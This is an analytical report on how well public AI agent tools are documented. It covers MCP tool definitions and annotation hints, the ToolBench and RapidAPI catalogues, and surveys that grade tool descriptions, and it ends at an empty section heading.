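# How well public AI agent tools are documented, and what agents can infer about risk from the descriptions

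## What an agent can read about a tool before calling it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing one action after another. The model itself only produces text, so to read a calendar, send an email or change a database, the agent needs tools, which are pieces of software that run when the model calls them. The model receives a tool's name, a line or two of description and a list of parameters (the values a caller has to supply), but almost never the tool's code. It has to infer from this information what the tool does, whether it suits the task and whether a call could do harm. Researchers have begun to examine such information in bulk, in public collections of tools, to study how much a model could learn from it.

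### From the tool list to the call

Function calling is a model's ability to output a structured request that other software executes as a call to a tool. The request contains the tool's name and a value for each parameter the model sets. A developer who writes a handful of tools for one product can describe them in whatever style suits the model in use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs, so an agent can use tools written by people its developer has never met. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The application that runs the model and connects it to servers, such as a chat app or coding assistant, is called the host. Many of the specification's rules apply to the "client", the part of the host that communicates with a server, but the distinction does not matter here. Anthropic's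 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build with MCP recently passed 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year.

A simple exchange shows where the text comes in. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, trace what happens when a user asks for Apple's income in the third quarter of 2025:

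1. The host asks each connected server for its tools, and each server returns a list of tool definitions.
2. The host puts the names, descriptions and parameter lists into the model's context (the text that the model reads before it produces its next output), next to the user's question.
3. The model picks a tool, here `get_financial_statement`, and fills in the arguments: `AAPL` for the company and `quarterly_income_statement` for the type of statement.
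4. The host passes this request to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result.
5. The model reads the result and writes the answer.

By the third step, the model has chosen a tool and its arguments. Its only information about the tool came from the definitions and whatever it may have learned in training about a well-known service. The server's code may be on someone else's machine, and even when the code is public, no step in this sequence shows it to the model.

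A person may stand between the third and fourth steps. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call and that hosts ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The person asked to confirm has not seen the code either. The protocol version released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lets a server respond to a call with a question before acting. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, gave the example of a query that would delete data. This is useful, but it depends on the server's author having thought to include the question, which arrives after the model has chosen the tool.

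### A tool definition and its blanks

A tool definition is everything that a server shows about a tool: its name, its description, its input schema and any annotations. Here is a short one, invented for illustration:

```json
{
  "name": "sync_contacts",
  "description": "Sync contacts",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "mode": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["mode"]
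  }
}
```

Suppose a user with a new phone asks an agent to get the address book up to date. `sync_contacts` looks like the right tool. Before calling it, a careful person would want to know several things that the definition leaves open:

- Which way do the contacts travel? The tool might copy them from the phone to an online account, from the account to the phone, or both ways.
- Does it delete anything? Some synchronisation programs merge two lists. Others make one list identical to the other, and on a new phone with an empty address book that could mean emptying the account.
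- Who receives the data? The definition names no service, and a contact list holds other people's names, numbers and addresses.
- Can the user undo it? A backup before each run would make a mistake cheap. Without one it may be permanent.

The schema also requires a value for `mode` but accepts any string, so the model has to invent one, perhaps `full`, `merge` or `safe`. If the server rejects unknown values, the model gets an error and can try again. If the server silently uses a default instead, it starts sending the contacts.

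`sync_contacts` provides more than the Model Context Protocol requires. The protocol's official schema requires only a name and an input schema for each tool, so a tool with no description would still be valid.

A tool's author can supply the missing information in several places, and survey results depend on which of these places the survey covers. The tool description is a free-text field, here "Sync contacts". A parameter description explains a single parameter inside the input schema, which is the machine-readable list of parameters, their types and which ones are required. The specification's weather example describes its `location` parameter as "City name or zip code", but `mode` has no description. Annotations are a separate block of optional true-or-false hints about how the tool behaves, and `sync_contacts` has none.

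A tool can be clear without parameter descriptions. The official schema includes a sample tool, `calculate_sum`, with the description "Add two numbers" and two unexplained parameters, `a` and `b`, whose meaning is obvious. Missing descriptions become a problem when a tool can do several different things and its name and description fit all of them.

### The four hints

MCP added annotations in its March 2025 revision. They consist of a display title and four hints. The official schema defines each hint and gives the default value a host should assume when the server omits the hint. The maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), adds an example of what a host might do with each hint.

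| Hint | Meaning | Default | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | If true, the tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog when true |
| `destructiveHint` | If true, the tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds | true | Show a warning before the call when true |
| `idempotentHint` | If true, repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure when true |
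| `openWorldHint` | If true, the tool may interact with an open world of external entities; if false, its domain is closed | true | Check the output for untrusted content when true |

The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. The schema gives web search as an example of an open-world tool and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. The boundary depends on the setting. The maintainers note that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine.

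Taken together, the defaults are pessimistic. A host that follows them will treat `sync_contacts` as a tool that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world, which seems about right. But the host would have to treat `calculate_sum` the same way, because it has no annotations either. The defaults protect the user but don't distinguish dangerous unannotated tools from harmless ones, and a host that asked for confirmation before every addition would soon annoy people. The maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. They also describe developers of autonomous agents who regard confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which limits what the software can reach.

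If `sync_contacts` were accurately annotated as destructive, open-world, and not read-only, the agent's host could tell that the tool might delete data or send it off the machine. The four true-or-false hints cannot specify which copy of the address book is at risk, who would receive the data, or whether a backup exists, so the agent must rely on the prose description for those details. In March 2026, the maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including a hint for secrets and a scheme for marking how sensitive data is. All five were still drafts or early proposals.

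The model may also not see the annotation hints. In the workflow that Hasan and colleagues trace, the model receives a tool's name, description and input schema. Annotations are meant for the host, which can use them to decide whether to ask the user for approval without showing them to the model. The user may not see them either, as the maintainers knew of no host that displayed annotation values in its approval prompts.

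The specification requires hosts to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server's author writes them and can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The official schema adds that hosts should "never" base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use an annotation it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, every annotation is a hint, and each host decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, most hosts trust any server the user has installed and draw no finer distinctions. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on the hints, but someone who installs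 a server found on the internet has much less reason to, and their host may well treat both cases alike.

The tool description needs the same caution, because it comes from the same author and isn't checked against the code. Even an honest author can describe a tool incorrectly, or change the code and forget to update the description.

### Where the text comes from

The software kits for building servers generate only part of a tool definition automatically, and the rest stays blank unless somebody fills it in. This explains much of the missing information.

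The most direct way to describe a tool is to write the text by hand. In *Tools*, a guide from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, a server's developer registers each tool by passing a name, a description, an input schema and the function to run. The guide sensibly advises developers to be specific about what the tool does, clear about inputs and honest about limits, such as "Only supports US cities". Its own examples are terser. A tool named `lookup` takes a `userId` with no explanation, and none of the examples sets any annotations.

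A tool's description can omit important information that is in its source code. For example, the tool `incrementCounter` has the description "Increment and return your counter". A comment in the source notes that, unless the server's operator has set up a login system, every caller shares one counter under the name "anonymous". A model that sees only the description doesn't have this information, and the word "your" suggests that each caller has a separate counter.

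The input schema usually comes from a type definition, which states in the code what kind of value each parameter takes. Cloudflare's examples write these definitions with a library called Zod. The program needs the types anyway, so including them in the schema takes no extra effort, but a parameter gets a description only if the author adds one with `.describe()`. Even without a description, a good type can give the model useful information. In the guide's `search` example, the parameter `category` accepts only `docs`, `blog` or `api`, so the model can see every choice. If `sync_contacts` had restricted `mode` to `merge` and `mirror`, the model would at least have known its options, though perhaps not that `mirror` deletes.

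Some kits take a tool's description from the docstring, the comment that Python programmers put at the top of a function to explain it. These kits produce no description when the docstring is missing. Docstrings often explain the parameters in a block headed "Args:", and a kit that copies the whole docstring into the tool description leaves the parameter descriptions in the schema empty. A scanner that checks only the schema would then count those parameters as undocumented, even though the tool description explains them.

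Hasan and colleagues reproduce a tool description from a server for Yahoo Finance share prices. The description lists valid values for a parameter named `period` and gives "start and end" as an alternative, but it doesn't list `start` or `end` as parameters or give a date format. In their scenario, a model asked about last March uses `period` instead and fetches several years of prices. With a modified server that lists `start_date` and `end_date` in the format yyyy-mm-dd, the model requests only the dates it needs.

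The last route is to convert an existing API specification, the machine-readable list of operations that many web services publish for programmers, usually in the OpenAPI format. A converter can turn each operation into a tool, which gives an agent access to a large service with very little work. But it can copy only what the specification contains, so if an operation's summary is blank or the explanation is on a separate web page, the tool's description will lack that information too. A programmer could look it up or ask a colleague, but a model with only the definition in its context can't.

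### What the surveys look for

The surveys of public tools use different checklists, but most of their items fall under five headings: purpose, parameters, naming, limits and side effects.

The plainest weakness in a tool description is failing to explain the tool's purpose. "Sync contacts", for example, only repeats the tool's name. The next is failing to explain parameters, and `mode` is the typical case. Hasan and colleagues call such weaknesses "smells", a programmers' term for recurring patterns that tend to cause trouble but are not formal errors. Their list includes Unclear Purpose and Opaque Parameters.

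Names matter because they are sometimes the only text the model gets. The specification limits their length and recommends a set of characters, but it doesn't prescribe a naming style. Its three examples of valid names, `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list`, each follow a different convention. Names have to be unique only within a server, so an agent with two servers may find two tools called `search` and have to tell them apart by their descriptions.

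Limits are the conditions under which a tool fails or behaves differently, such as the largest file it accepts or how long it keeps data. The specification recommends that the description of a tool for creating shopping baskets include when baskets expire, so that the model has this information before it creates one.

A side effect is a change or data flow that a call causes beyond the result it returns, such as the deletions and the upload in `sync_contacts`. Unlike the other gaps, an undeclared side effect, one that is in the code but missing from the definition, can't be found by reading the definition. A reader can see that `mode` has no explanation, and a program can count such cases across thousands of tools, but nothing in the definition shows that `sync_contacts` sends a copy of every address to an advertising company. Finding that out requires the source code or a test run that records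 what the tool does.

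## Documentation in function-calling catalogues built from web APIs

Before MCP existed, researchers who wanted to teach language models to use tools needed thousands of them, and web APIs were the obvious source. A web API is a set of operations, such as returning a weather forecast or a share price, that an organisation lets other people's programs call over the internet. Providers list their APIs in online marketplaces and explain the operations to programmers there. A script can copy these listings and turn every operation into a tool definition, but any gaps in the listings carry over.

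### From marketplace listing to tool definition

ToolBench is among the most widely used of these catalogues. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built it from RapidAPI, a marketplace where one key gives a developer access to thousands of services. They collected 10,853 listings with 53,190 operations between them. (They use "tool" for a whole listing and "API" for a single operation. A model calls operations one at a time, so an operation is the equivalent of a tool in MCP.)

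For each listing, they copied the name, description and host's web address. For each operation, they copied the name, description, required and optional parameters, request body, sample code, an example response and the HTTP method. The method identifies the type of request, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it. MCP requires much less information about a tool.

Qin and colleagues then cut the collection to 16,464 operations from 3,451 listings, which they describe as high-quality. Their filter called each operation and discarded those that did not work, took too long, or returned error messages or raw web-page code. "High-quality" therefore means that an operation worked when they tried it in 2023. The filter did not check descriptions, so an operation with no explanation could pass.

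ChatGPT received the copied text through its function-calling feature. It also wrote the dataset's user requests from the same documentation. This may have hidden some of the gaps, because a request written from a tool's documentation is unlikely to depend on something the documentation omits, as a real user's request might.

Other projects applied the same method to more sources. *API Pack* (2024) drew on RapidAPI and three other hubs that publish OpenAPI specifications, and ended up with 11,213 APIs and 88,253 distinct operations.

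### The record for "Get Character By ID"

*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) prints one ToolBench record to show the format. The record has several faults, though the paper does not present it as a bad example, and a single record can't show how common its faults are.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Get Character By ID |
| Descriptive text | Gets an individual character by ID, with two options, Limit and Step |
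| HTTP method | GET |
| Required parameters | `id`, of type NUMBER, with an empty description and an empty default |
| Optional parameters | None |
| Saved test response | An error message asking for a valid number for the character id |

(The descriptive text appears under the label "url", which is probably a slip.)

A model can infer from this that the operation looks up one character and needs a number. By convention, a GET request only reads data, so a call is probably harmless. If the user supplies the number, the model can make a correct call without a description of `id`.

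The description doesn't identify the characters, who might come from a film, a cartoon or a video game. The listing's name might settle this, since ToolBench adds it to the function name that the model receives, as in `searchvideos_for_vimeo`. Finding the right ID is harder, because a user is likely to ask about a character by name, and nothing in the record explains how to get from a name to an ID or what range the IDs cover. The model would have to find another operation that lists characters, or guess the ID.

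The two options are a different kind of fault because the text describes them but the parameter lists omit them. Limit caps the number of responses, and Step skips some characters. Both would make sense for an operation that returns many characters, so the provider may have pasted the text from one. Here the worst likely result is a failed call or an ignored setting. The same mismatch would matter much more if the missing option were a preview mode on a tool that deletes files.

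An example response could have filled some of these gaps by showing what a character looks like in the data, but the saved response is an error. The filter was supposed to remove operations that returned errors. The empty default may have caused the error, because an automatic test would have had no sample number to send.

The HTTP method is the best clue in the record about side effects, but the model may never receive it. The function definitions that Chen and colleagues reproduce elsewhere contain a name, a description and parameters, but no method. Some descriptions also give very little detail. One operation for YouTube videos is described as "Stream or download info", which could mean that it fetches a video or only information about one.

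### What later users of ToolBench found

Several research groups reused ToolBench and had to clean it first. *ToolGrad* (2025) reports operations with names such as "test_v5" and "test_for_test", apparently left over from providers' own experiments. *APIGen* (2024) calls some of the descriptions "noisy and unusable" and replaces them with newly generated ones. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many RapidAPI documents were incomplete, for example because they lacked parameter types or a description of what the tool does.

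Xiong and colleagues say only "many" and give no count. The figures these projects do report are for operations that passed a filter, and each filter tested something different.

| Work | Before filtering | After filtering | What an operation had to do to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 53,190 | 16,464 | Work, respond quickly and return usable data |
| *APIGen* | 16,464 | 3,539 | Take at least one parameter and run |
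| *ToolGrad* | ToolBench's library | 15,368 | Pass a language model's check of its annotations, then succeed once within ten attempts |
| Xiong and colleagues | 3,225 (test set) | 1,067 | Return a result that did not indicate a dead or blocked service |

The two thirds of the test set in the last row were missing, blocked or closed to the researchers' subscription, so that figure doesn't measure how many operations had bad documentation. *ToolGrad* comes closest to measuring the quality of the text. If it started from all 16,464 operations, its two rounds together removed about 7%, so the language model rejected at most about 7% for poor annotations. But it was one small model, and it was judging whether operations were good enough for generating training data. An operation with a clear name and an unexplained `id` might well have passed.

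*ToolFactory* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rates RapidAPI's documentation more favourably. It sorts API documentation into three grades and says that RapidAPI's typically belongs in the top one, where documents follow a template and give all the information needed for a call. In the middle grade, details are buried in general text. In the bottom grade, the operation's name may be the only clue to its use. The paper's own collection of 167 documents, covering 744 operations from another directory, is mostly in the middle grade.

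I don't think the two assessments conflict as much as they seem to.

RapidAPI's template has a description field for every parameter, but providers can leave it blank. In "Get Character By ID", for example, the description field for `id` is empty.

The two groups also repaired the gaps differently. Xiong and colleagues completed some documents by hand, then gave these to GPT-4o as examples, together with each unfinished document and the results of real calls. They needed complete documentation because their experiment involved removing parts of it. Their instructions allowed GPT-4o to make up sample values from an operation's name and purpose, which is reasonable for a test set. However, later readers can't tell from the finished documents which guesses are good or which sentences came from the provider.

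Ni and colleagues focused on parameter values, because wrong values caused most failures in their generated tools. For a parameter with no usable value, their system finds up to ten similar parameters in tools that already work, five by name and five by description. It tries their values one at a time and keeps one that produces a proper response. This could find a working number for `id`, but it would not reveal which character a user wanted.

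### Faults that programmers already knew

Most of these weaknesses predate AI agents. Software engineers had long studied how readable, complete and usable API documentation was for human programmers. *gDoc* (2023) describes a system that generates this documentation as a table, with a row for each parameter and columns for its type, whether it is required, a description and an example. An MCP input schema holds much the same information. The system addresses missing parameter explanations and inconsistent explanations of the same parameter in different APIs, two problems that tool surveys later counted as well. It takes examples from logs of real requests, and the paper reports an adoption rate above 80% for the generated descriptions and examples.

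*gDoc* also notes that earlier methods, which collected scattered information about an API from the web, did badly on obscure APIs because people mostly write about popular ones. A language model that relies on its training to fill gaps in the documentation probably has the same problem.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DOCSCHISEL* that an agent has to turn documentation directly into a call, so it needs to know when to use a tool, what restrictions apply and how to interpret the result. They inspected 14 datasets with 24,955 tools, about two thirds of them from Qin and colleagues' catalogue, and identified 17 kinds of information. All 14 datasets provide a name and a description of what each tool does, and 12 provide parameter descriptions. Only four include usage examples, three give default values, and two state restrictions on when or how to call a tool.

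These are counts of datasets, not of tools. Lu and colleagues found that tools in the same dataset usually have the same fields, so they recorded which fields each dataset provides. A blank description like the one for `id` would not change the total.

### Newer catalogues and the missing side effects

The newer catalogues are cleaner, mainly because their builders discarded or repaired more. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, started with 49,937 web APIs, half of them from RapidAPI. When an API worked but lacked essential information, they called it and used the response to complete the documentation by hand. This is more trustworthy than asking a model to fill the gaps, because each addition is based on a real response. They also tested every API weekly and removed those that failed, which left 3,571, or 7.1%. They don't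 report how many documents they repaired, so the catalogue offers no evidence that providers now write better descriptions.

Other recent work still treats poor documentation as a problem. In *Tools are under-documented*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that incomplete and inconsistent documentation holds back tool retrieval, the task of finding the right tool in a large collection, and they use language models to add structured fields. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) notes that methods for shortening long documentation don't help when there is little or none to shorten. It instead lets an agent try the tools, has a second model study the results, and rewrites the descriptions accordingly. This is sensible for a character lookup, but testing whether `sync_contacts` empties an address book could itself empty it.

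The 17 kinds of information in *DOCSCHISEL* include neither a statement of side effects nor the HTTP method. A warning that a tool deletes data could appear in its general description or as a restriction on its use, but Lu and colleagues counted the fields and did not check the text for warnings.

The way researchers select tools may explain why they paid so little attention to side effects. Zhang and Zhu kept only APIs that work without an authentication key, and Ni and colleagues did the same, partly to avoid safety concerns. Tools that send a person's email or edit their calendar normally have to identify the user's account, so this rule excludes most of them. Weekly automatic testing also suits an API that returns weather forecasts better than one that makes payments. The resulting catalogues probably contain far more lookups than dangerous operations, so their builders could leave side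 effects undocumented without causing themselves much trouble.

Ni and colleagues' software can also export its tools as OpenAPI files for import into GPTs, OpenAI's customised versions of ChatGPT. Any blank operation descriptions would presumably stay blank after the import. Ni and colleagues did not survey the tools that GPTs use, known as actions, or the ChatGPT plugins that came before them, and the ToolBench figures do not measure how well either is documented.

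Even a lookup can count against a quota that its documentation doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues ran tests through their own RapidAPI accounts and found that some services allowed only five calls a month. The record for "Get Character By ID" has no field for a quota, so an agent guessing at a character's ID could use up a month's calls on a service with such a limit before finding the right one.

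## Surveys that grade the wording of descriptions

Counting a catalogue's fields shows whether it has room for an explanation, but not whether the explanation is good. Two research groups have used language models to grade the wording of descriptions for public MCP servers. Hasan and colleagues scored 856 tools and found at least one "smell", a sign of a poor description, in 97.1% of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 servers and reported repeated tool names in 73%. Both figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a fault.

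### Six components and three graders

To find servers, Hasan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies that evaluate MCP servers and kept four that tested real servers and had released both their code and the servers. These studies supplied 103 servers as of August 2025. Organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Airbnb officially maintain 23 of them, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. The researchers requested the tool list from each server, as a host would, so they worked from the text that a model would receive.

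To set a standard for grading, they started from Anthropic's documentation and used OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and compiles reports, to find 15 more sources of advice, including tutorials, blog posts, Reddit threads and research articles. Two authors read these separately and settled on six components that a good tool description should have.

Three fairly small models from different companies (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored every tool from 1 to 5 on each component. The researchers averaged the three scores and recorded a smell wherever the average fell below 3.

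For the purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search`, the models gave scores of 3, 2 and 3. The average is about 2.7, so the tool has the smell Unclear Purpose. On this scale, a 3 means that the description has a basic explanation without details of behaviour or output, and a 2 means that the explanation is vague or incomplete. Two of the three models therefore gave `airbnb_search` a passing score, and a majority vote would have cleared it. Under averaging, a single 2 is enough to fail a tool unless another model gives it at least a 4. (Another tool, `find_nearby_places`, got three 5s.)

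| Component | What earns a 3 | Sources that mention it, of 15 | Agreement between models | Smell | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A basic explanation | 9 | 0.82 | Unclear Purpose | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | An implied context for use | 4 | 0.85 | Missing Usage Guidelines | 89.3% |
| Limitations | A vague or incomplete statement of limits | 2 | 0.84 | Unstated Limitations | 89.8% |
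| Parameter explanation | Basic information about parameters | 8 | 0.90 | Opaque Parameters | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Two to three sentences | 3 | 0.76 | Underspecified or Incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples | An even mix of explanation and examples | 3 | 0.62 | Exemplar Issues | 77.9% |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlation coefficients, which compare the differences between graders with the differences between tools. A value of 1 means the three models agreed on every tool's score. By the usual convention, agreement is moderate for examples and good for everything else.

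Some of the passing standards are low. Even a vague statement of a tool's limits earns a 3, and about nine in ten tools lacked that. Only two of the 15 sources recommend stating limits, although Anthropic's documentation does, so many tool authors may never have seen the advice.

The low-scoring descriptions are mostly just short. PayPal's own server has a tool called `create_invoice` with the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A community server describes `read_mail` as "Retrieves the content of a specific email." A reader can tell roughly what each tool does, but the PayPal description leaves open whether the customer receives the invoice immediately and whether the user can cancel it. A careful person would want to know both before approving the call.

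PayPal's example is not unusual for an official server. Hasan and colleagues compared the median scores of official and community servers on each component and found no statistically significant difference. The comparison included only 23 official servers, so it could have missed a modest gap, but its test statistics suggest that any gap is small. For an official server and a community server picked at random, the chance that one particular type scored higher is between 41% and 53%, depending on the component. A well-known company's name on a server is therefore weak evidence that its tools have good descriptions.

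### What the 97.1% counts

A tool counts towards the 97.1% if it falls short on any one component. Each component the researchers require therefore raises the figure, and their breakdown shows by how much.

| Components required | Tools that pass all of them | Tools with at least one smell |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 376 | 56.1% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 89 | 89.6% |
| The above and limitations | 64 | 92.5% |
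| The above and parameter explanation | 26 | 97.0% |
| The above and examples | 25 | 97.1% |

Most of the rise comes from requiring advice on when to use the tool. The same scores give 56% if only a clear purpose is required and 90% if guidelines are required too. The count of 25 leaves out length, and adding a length requirement could only lower it.

Under Hasan and colleagues' grading instructions, `calculate_sum`, described as "Add two numbers", would score 1 for length because the description is a single phrase, 1 for guidelines because it gives no usage advice, and 1 for limitations because it states no caveats. It would score another 1 for leaving `a` and `b` unexplained. The tool would be in the 97.1% alongside `sync_contacts`, even though its description is clear and `sync_contacts` might delete every contact in an address book.

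The headline result therefore measures how far descriptions fall short of thorough documentation, not how many would mislead a model. In the same researchers' experiments, agents often did about as well when descriptions left out some of the components.

The breakdown also shows that descriptions that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. About 92 tools have adequate guidelines on when to use them, and 89 of these also have a clear statement of what the tool does. Parameter explanations are a partial exception. About 134 tools have adequate ones, but only 26 of these also meet the standard for purpose, guidelines and limitations.

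#### Examples

The score for examples is the hardest to interpret. Under the graders' instructions, a description without examples can earn a 5 if its explanation is complete, and a 1 is for a description that consists only of examples. The description of `read_mail` is one sentence of explanation with no examples, so it doesn't fit the definition of a 1.

Yet the median score for examples was 1.0 among the tools of one benchmark, whose descriptions the researchers later rewrote. It is very unlikely that half of those descriptions contained only examples. The models probably marked descriptions down for having no examples, despite their instructions, which may also be why they agreed least on this component. This has almost no effect on the headline result, because only one tool passes the other four components in the breakdown and fails this one.

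#### Parameters

The meaning of "opaque parameters" depends on whether the graders gave credit for parameter descriptions in the input schema. Hasan and colleagues extracted the schema together with the tool description and prepared both for grading, so the models probably had it. But the instructions assign the lowest score to parameters that are "not explained or only provided in schema form". (The published prompt has a slot for the tool's data without a list of the fields that went into it. If the schema was missing, the models couldn't have given credit for it anyway.)

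The 84.3% is therefore the share of tools whose free-text description leaves the parameters largely unexplained, even if the schema explains them. If a developer followed Cloudflare's guide and used `.describe()` to attach a clear explanation to every parameter, the explanations would all be in the schema, where a model could read them, but the tool could still get a 1.

Hasan and colleagues have some grounds for their rule, because they treat the schema as a list of names and data types, which is all many schemas contain. But their survey doesn't show how often a model has to guess what a parameter means.

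#### Side effects and sampling

None of the six components is about side effects. A warning that a tool deletes files might earn credit under purpose, which rewards a clear account of the tool's behaviour, or under limitations, which covers constraints and what the tool doesn't return, but no score requires such a warning. A description of `sync_contacts` could explain the tool's function, list its modes, advise when to use it and give the maximum number of contacts without mentioning that it copies the address book to another company. The graders had no access to the source code, so they couldn't have noticed the omission. The 25 tools that passed are well described by this standard, but they aren't necessarily safe.

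The sample also limits how far the percentages apply. The servers had all appeared in research benchmarks, whose builders need servers that work and do something useful, so they might be better documented than the average public server, though these data can't confirm it. The tools also come in groups of about eight to a server, often with the same author, so they provide less independent evidence than 856 separate tools would. A figure such as 97.1% describes these tools precisely but supports only a rough claim, such as "the great majority", about public servers in general.

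### How far to trust the models' scores

The three models' agreement shows that they applied the instructions in a similar way, but their scores could still be wrong, because models given the same instructions can make the same mistake. Hasan and colleagues did not check the scores against human graders, arguing that models are the ones that use tool descriptions. They acknowledge that the cut-off of 3 is subjective and that the scores depend on the wording of the prompt.

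The reason for using models as graders is sensible, but rating a description is a different task from using it. A model could give `read_mail` a low score for guidelines and still call it correctly every time, or give a fluent description a high score and then misuse the tool. The prompt also asks for all six scores at once, so a low score on one component may pull down the others.

The cut-off matters less than the `airbnb_search` example might suggest. In the benchmark whose tools the researchers later rewrote, the median score was 2.0 for purpose, one point below the threshold, and 1.0 for guidelines, limitations and parameter explanation. A slightly more lenient rule would therefore probably have left most of the smells in place.

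There is more reason to doubt scores at the top of the scale. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite those descriptions to cover the missing components, and the same three graders then gave median scores between 4.7 and 5 on all six. High scores were to be expected, because GPT-4.1 mini had written the new text using the scoring rubric and was also one of the graders. Some of the new text was still poor. The limitations added for a share-price tool included the remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which would puzzle most people and gave the model little it could use.

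Hasan and colleagues recommend that registries scan the servers they list and publish the results. Glama, a public registry, does something similar by scoring every tool from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. These scores make up 70% of a server's overall quality score. The scores may help users compare similar servers, and they give authors a reason to write more than a single phrase. But a longer description isn't necessarily more accurate, and an author who wants a high score can write a thorough one that doesn't match what the tool does.

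### Eighteen smells in 10,831 servers

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues collected the source code of servers from GitHub and four MCP platforms. They turned each program into a syntax tree (a representation of its structure) and searched the tree for the commands that register tools, adding new registration patterns until they could find no more. Each match paired a tool's description with the code that runs when a model calls the tool. They use "description" to mean a tool's name, text and schemas together, which is close to a tool definition.

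This method let the researchers examine thousands of servers without running any. They could also compare the descriptions with the code, to find ones that were wrong as well as ones that lacked detail. But the method covers only servers with public code and recognisable registration commands, so the researchers left out up to 1,678 servers that registered tools in non-standard ways.

They built their list of smells mostly from the bottom up. GPT-4o mini, a small model, read each pair and listed any problems it found. If a problem resembled an existing category, it joined that category, and if not, it started a new one. The researchers then matched the categories by hand to quality standards from the literature on software documentation. They ended up with 18 smells under four headings:

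- Accuracy is whether the description matches the code.
- Functionality is whether the description makes clear what the tool is for and when an agent should call it.
- Information completeness is whether it covers parameters, return values and side effects.
- Conciseness is whether it avoids repetition, irrelevant detail and needless jargon.

The table gives the researchers' count for each smell. Each percentage is that count divided by all 10,831 servers, which is how they calculate the one for repeated names. The last column shows the closest smell in the other survey.

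| Dimension | Smell | Cases | Share of 10,831 | Closest smell in Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning | 3,449 | 31.8% | None |
| Accuracy | Unclear boundaries | 1,137 | 10.5% | Unstated Limitations (89.8%) |
| Accuracy | Undeclared behaviour | 931 | 8.6% | None |
| Accuracy | Non-existent behaviour | 572 | 5.3% | None |
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter type | 203 | 1.9% | None |
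| Accuracy | Inconsistent behaviour | 72 | 0.7% | None |
| Functionality | Repeated tool names | 7,894 | 72.9% | None |
| Functionality | Confusing functional description | 3,572 | 33.0% | Unclear Purpose (56.0%) |
| Functionality | No trigger conditions | 2,972 | 27.4% | Missing Usage Guidelines (89.3%) |
| Functionality | Confusing trigger conditions | 1,583 | 14.6% | Missing Usage Guidelines (89.3%) |
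| Completeness | No description of return values | 3,093 | 28.6% | Partly Unclear Purpose (56.0%) |
| Completeness | No description of a parameter | 1,285 | 11.9% | Opaque Parameters (84.3%) |
| Completeness | Missing side effects | 773 | 7.1% | None |
| Completeness | No parameter type | 14 | 0.1% | None |
| Conciseness | Clutter with irrelevant details | 2,904 | 26.8% | None |
| Conciseness | Overuse of technical terms | 467 | 4.3% | None |
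| Conciseness | Useless qualifiers | 324 | 3.0% | None |
| Conciseness | Repeated functional description | 154 | 1.4% | None |

These percentages are less reliable than they look because it isn't clear what a "case" is. Wang and colleagues refer to the same counts in different places as servers, cases and tools. The percentages make sense if the counts are of servers. But if they are of tools, they should be divided by the total number of tools, which the researchers don't give, and the 73% would have no clear meaning.

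Even if the unit is servers, 10,831 may be too large a denominator. In their breakdown by programming language, the researchers class 2,436 servers as "Invalid" without defining the term. If these were repositories with no tools that the researchers could find, they couldn't have contributed any smells. That would leave 8,395 servers, and the share with repeated names would rise from 73% to 94%, with wrong parameter meanings from 32% to 41%, and with missing return values from 29% to 37%.

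A parameter's description is wrong when it doesn't match the schema or the code. If the description of `sync_contacts` presented `mode` as the transfer speed, but the code used it to choose between merging and overwriting, a model could pick `fast` and lose the user's contacts. A wrong description is worse than no description, because the model has no sign that it lacks the correct meaning.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o mini found wrong meanings almost three times as often as missing descriptions. Each problem went into a single category, so the wrong-meaning category may include some explanations that were only vague. Wang and colleagues report no manual check of the labels, so it's hard to say how many of the 3,449 are real errors.

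A missing description of return values is usually less serious. An agent can call a weather tool and see what comes back. The omission matters more when a tool changes something and the agent must tell from the result whether the change succeeded. If `create_invoice` returned only a number, an agent might mistake it for an error code and create the invoice again.

### When a repeated name does harm

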